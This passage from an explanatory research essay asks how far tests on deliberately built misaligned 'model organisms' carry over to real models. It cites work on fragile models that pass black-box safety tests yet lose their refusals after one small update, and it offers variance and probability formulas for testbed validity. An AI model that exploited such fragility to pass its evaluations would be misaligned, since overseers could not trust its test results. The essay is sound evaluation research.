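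Bakman and colleagues say that the construction extends to many other measures of error. They also built language models that behave this way. One version of Llama-3.2-3B gave safe answers to 95.4% of a set of harmful requests. That fell to 8.5% after a single update on 32 harmless examples, but only to 92.3% after an update on maths problems.

The theorem shows that such models can exist, not that they are common. The researchers deliberately trained their fragile models and do not claim that ordinary training produces them. A robust model and its fragile twin pass any black-box test with the same probability, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. By Bayes' rule, a pass therefore leaves the odds between them unchanged, and those odds may still strongly favour the robust model.

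The theorem also applies only to tests that don't change the model's weights. Someone who can train a copy of the model can update it and test it again, as He and colleagues did with their repaired models. Retesting provides evidence about the updates that were tried, though not about every possible update.

### Can this doubt be given a number?

The variance formula can include a term for differences between the testbed and the real target. In the earlier illustration, ten organisms gave a standard error of about 8 percentage points. If results on real models typically differed from those on organisms by a further 20 points, the standard error would be about 22. Even a thousand organisms would only reduce it to about 20, because the new term does not shrink as the sample grows.

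This correctly shows that more of the same data cannot remove the doubt. But a variance term treats errors in both directions as equally likely, whereas a missed cue makes a repair look better than it is. The 20 points are also a guess. Researchers could estimate part of the figure by testing a removal method on organisms built in many ways, as Szablewski and colleagues did for interpretability tools, but they cannot estimate the part that comes from cues or kinds of misalignment nobody has thought of.

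Another option is to cap confidence. Let c be confidence that the method works on similar organisms, v the probability that the testbed is a good guide to real models, and p the prior probability that the method works on a real model. If the testbed is a poor guide, its results reveal nothing and confidence stays at p. Overall confidence is then

v × c + (1 − v) × p

The table assumes that p is 10% and that the strict test is used, with a false-pass rate of 5%. It therefore uses a confidence of 70% after a pass on one new organism and 99.9% after passes on three.

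| Probability that the testbed is a good guide | One new organism passes | Three new organisms pass |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 64% | 91% |
| 60% | 46% | 64% |
| 30% | 28% | 37% |

Further passes on similar organisms would barely change the last column. If v is 30%, the team would gain much more from testing organisms built differently, or a model with a naturally occurring fault, than from adding a fourth similar organism.

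The obvious objection is that there is no reliable source for v. Estimating it would require a record of methods that passed on organisms and were later tried on naturally misaligned models, and there are few confirmed cases to try them on. Developers' arguments that a model is safe face a similar problem. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that outsiders may struggle to trust subjective probabilities that they cannot reproduce. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2026) nevertheless offers a method for assigning probabilities to confidence in such arguments, since a decision-maker has to judge whether that confidence is enough.

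The alternative is to state the doubt in words. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades the validity of studies as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", partly by whether researchers have tested other explanations for a result. On this scale, the fictional team's evidence might be reasonable for the claim about its own organism and insufficient for a claim about naturally misaligned models. Grades avoid false precision, but two readers may understand "caution" differently, and neither can weigh it against the consequences of being wrong.

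A range of values for v shows whether a decision depends on doubt about the testbed. If a company would deploy the repaired model only at 90% confidence, the table shows that three passes are enough only if the testbed is almost certainly a good guide. A single published value for v would hide that dependence. The paper should instead describe the gaps in its testing, for example that the team tested no prompts resembling the harmful training data and used organisms from only one recipe. Readers can then form their own estimate of v, and another team can run the missing tests.
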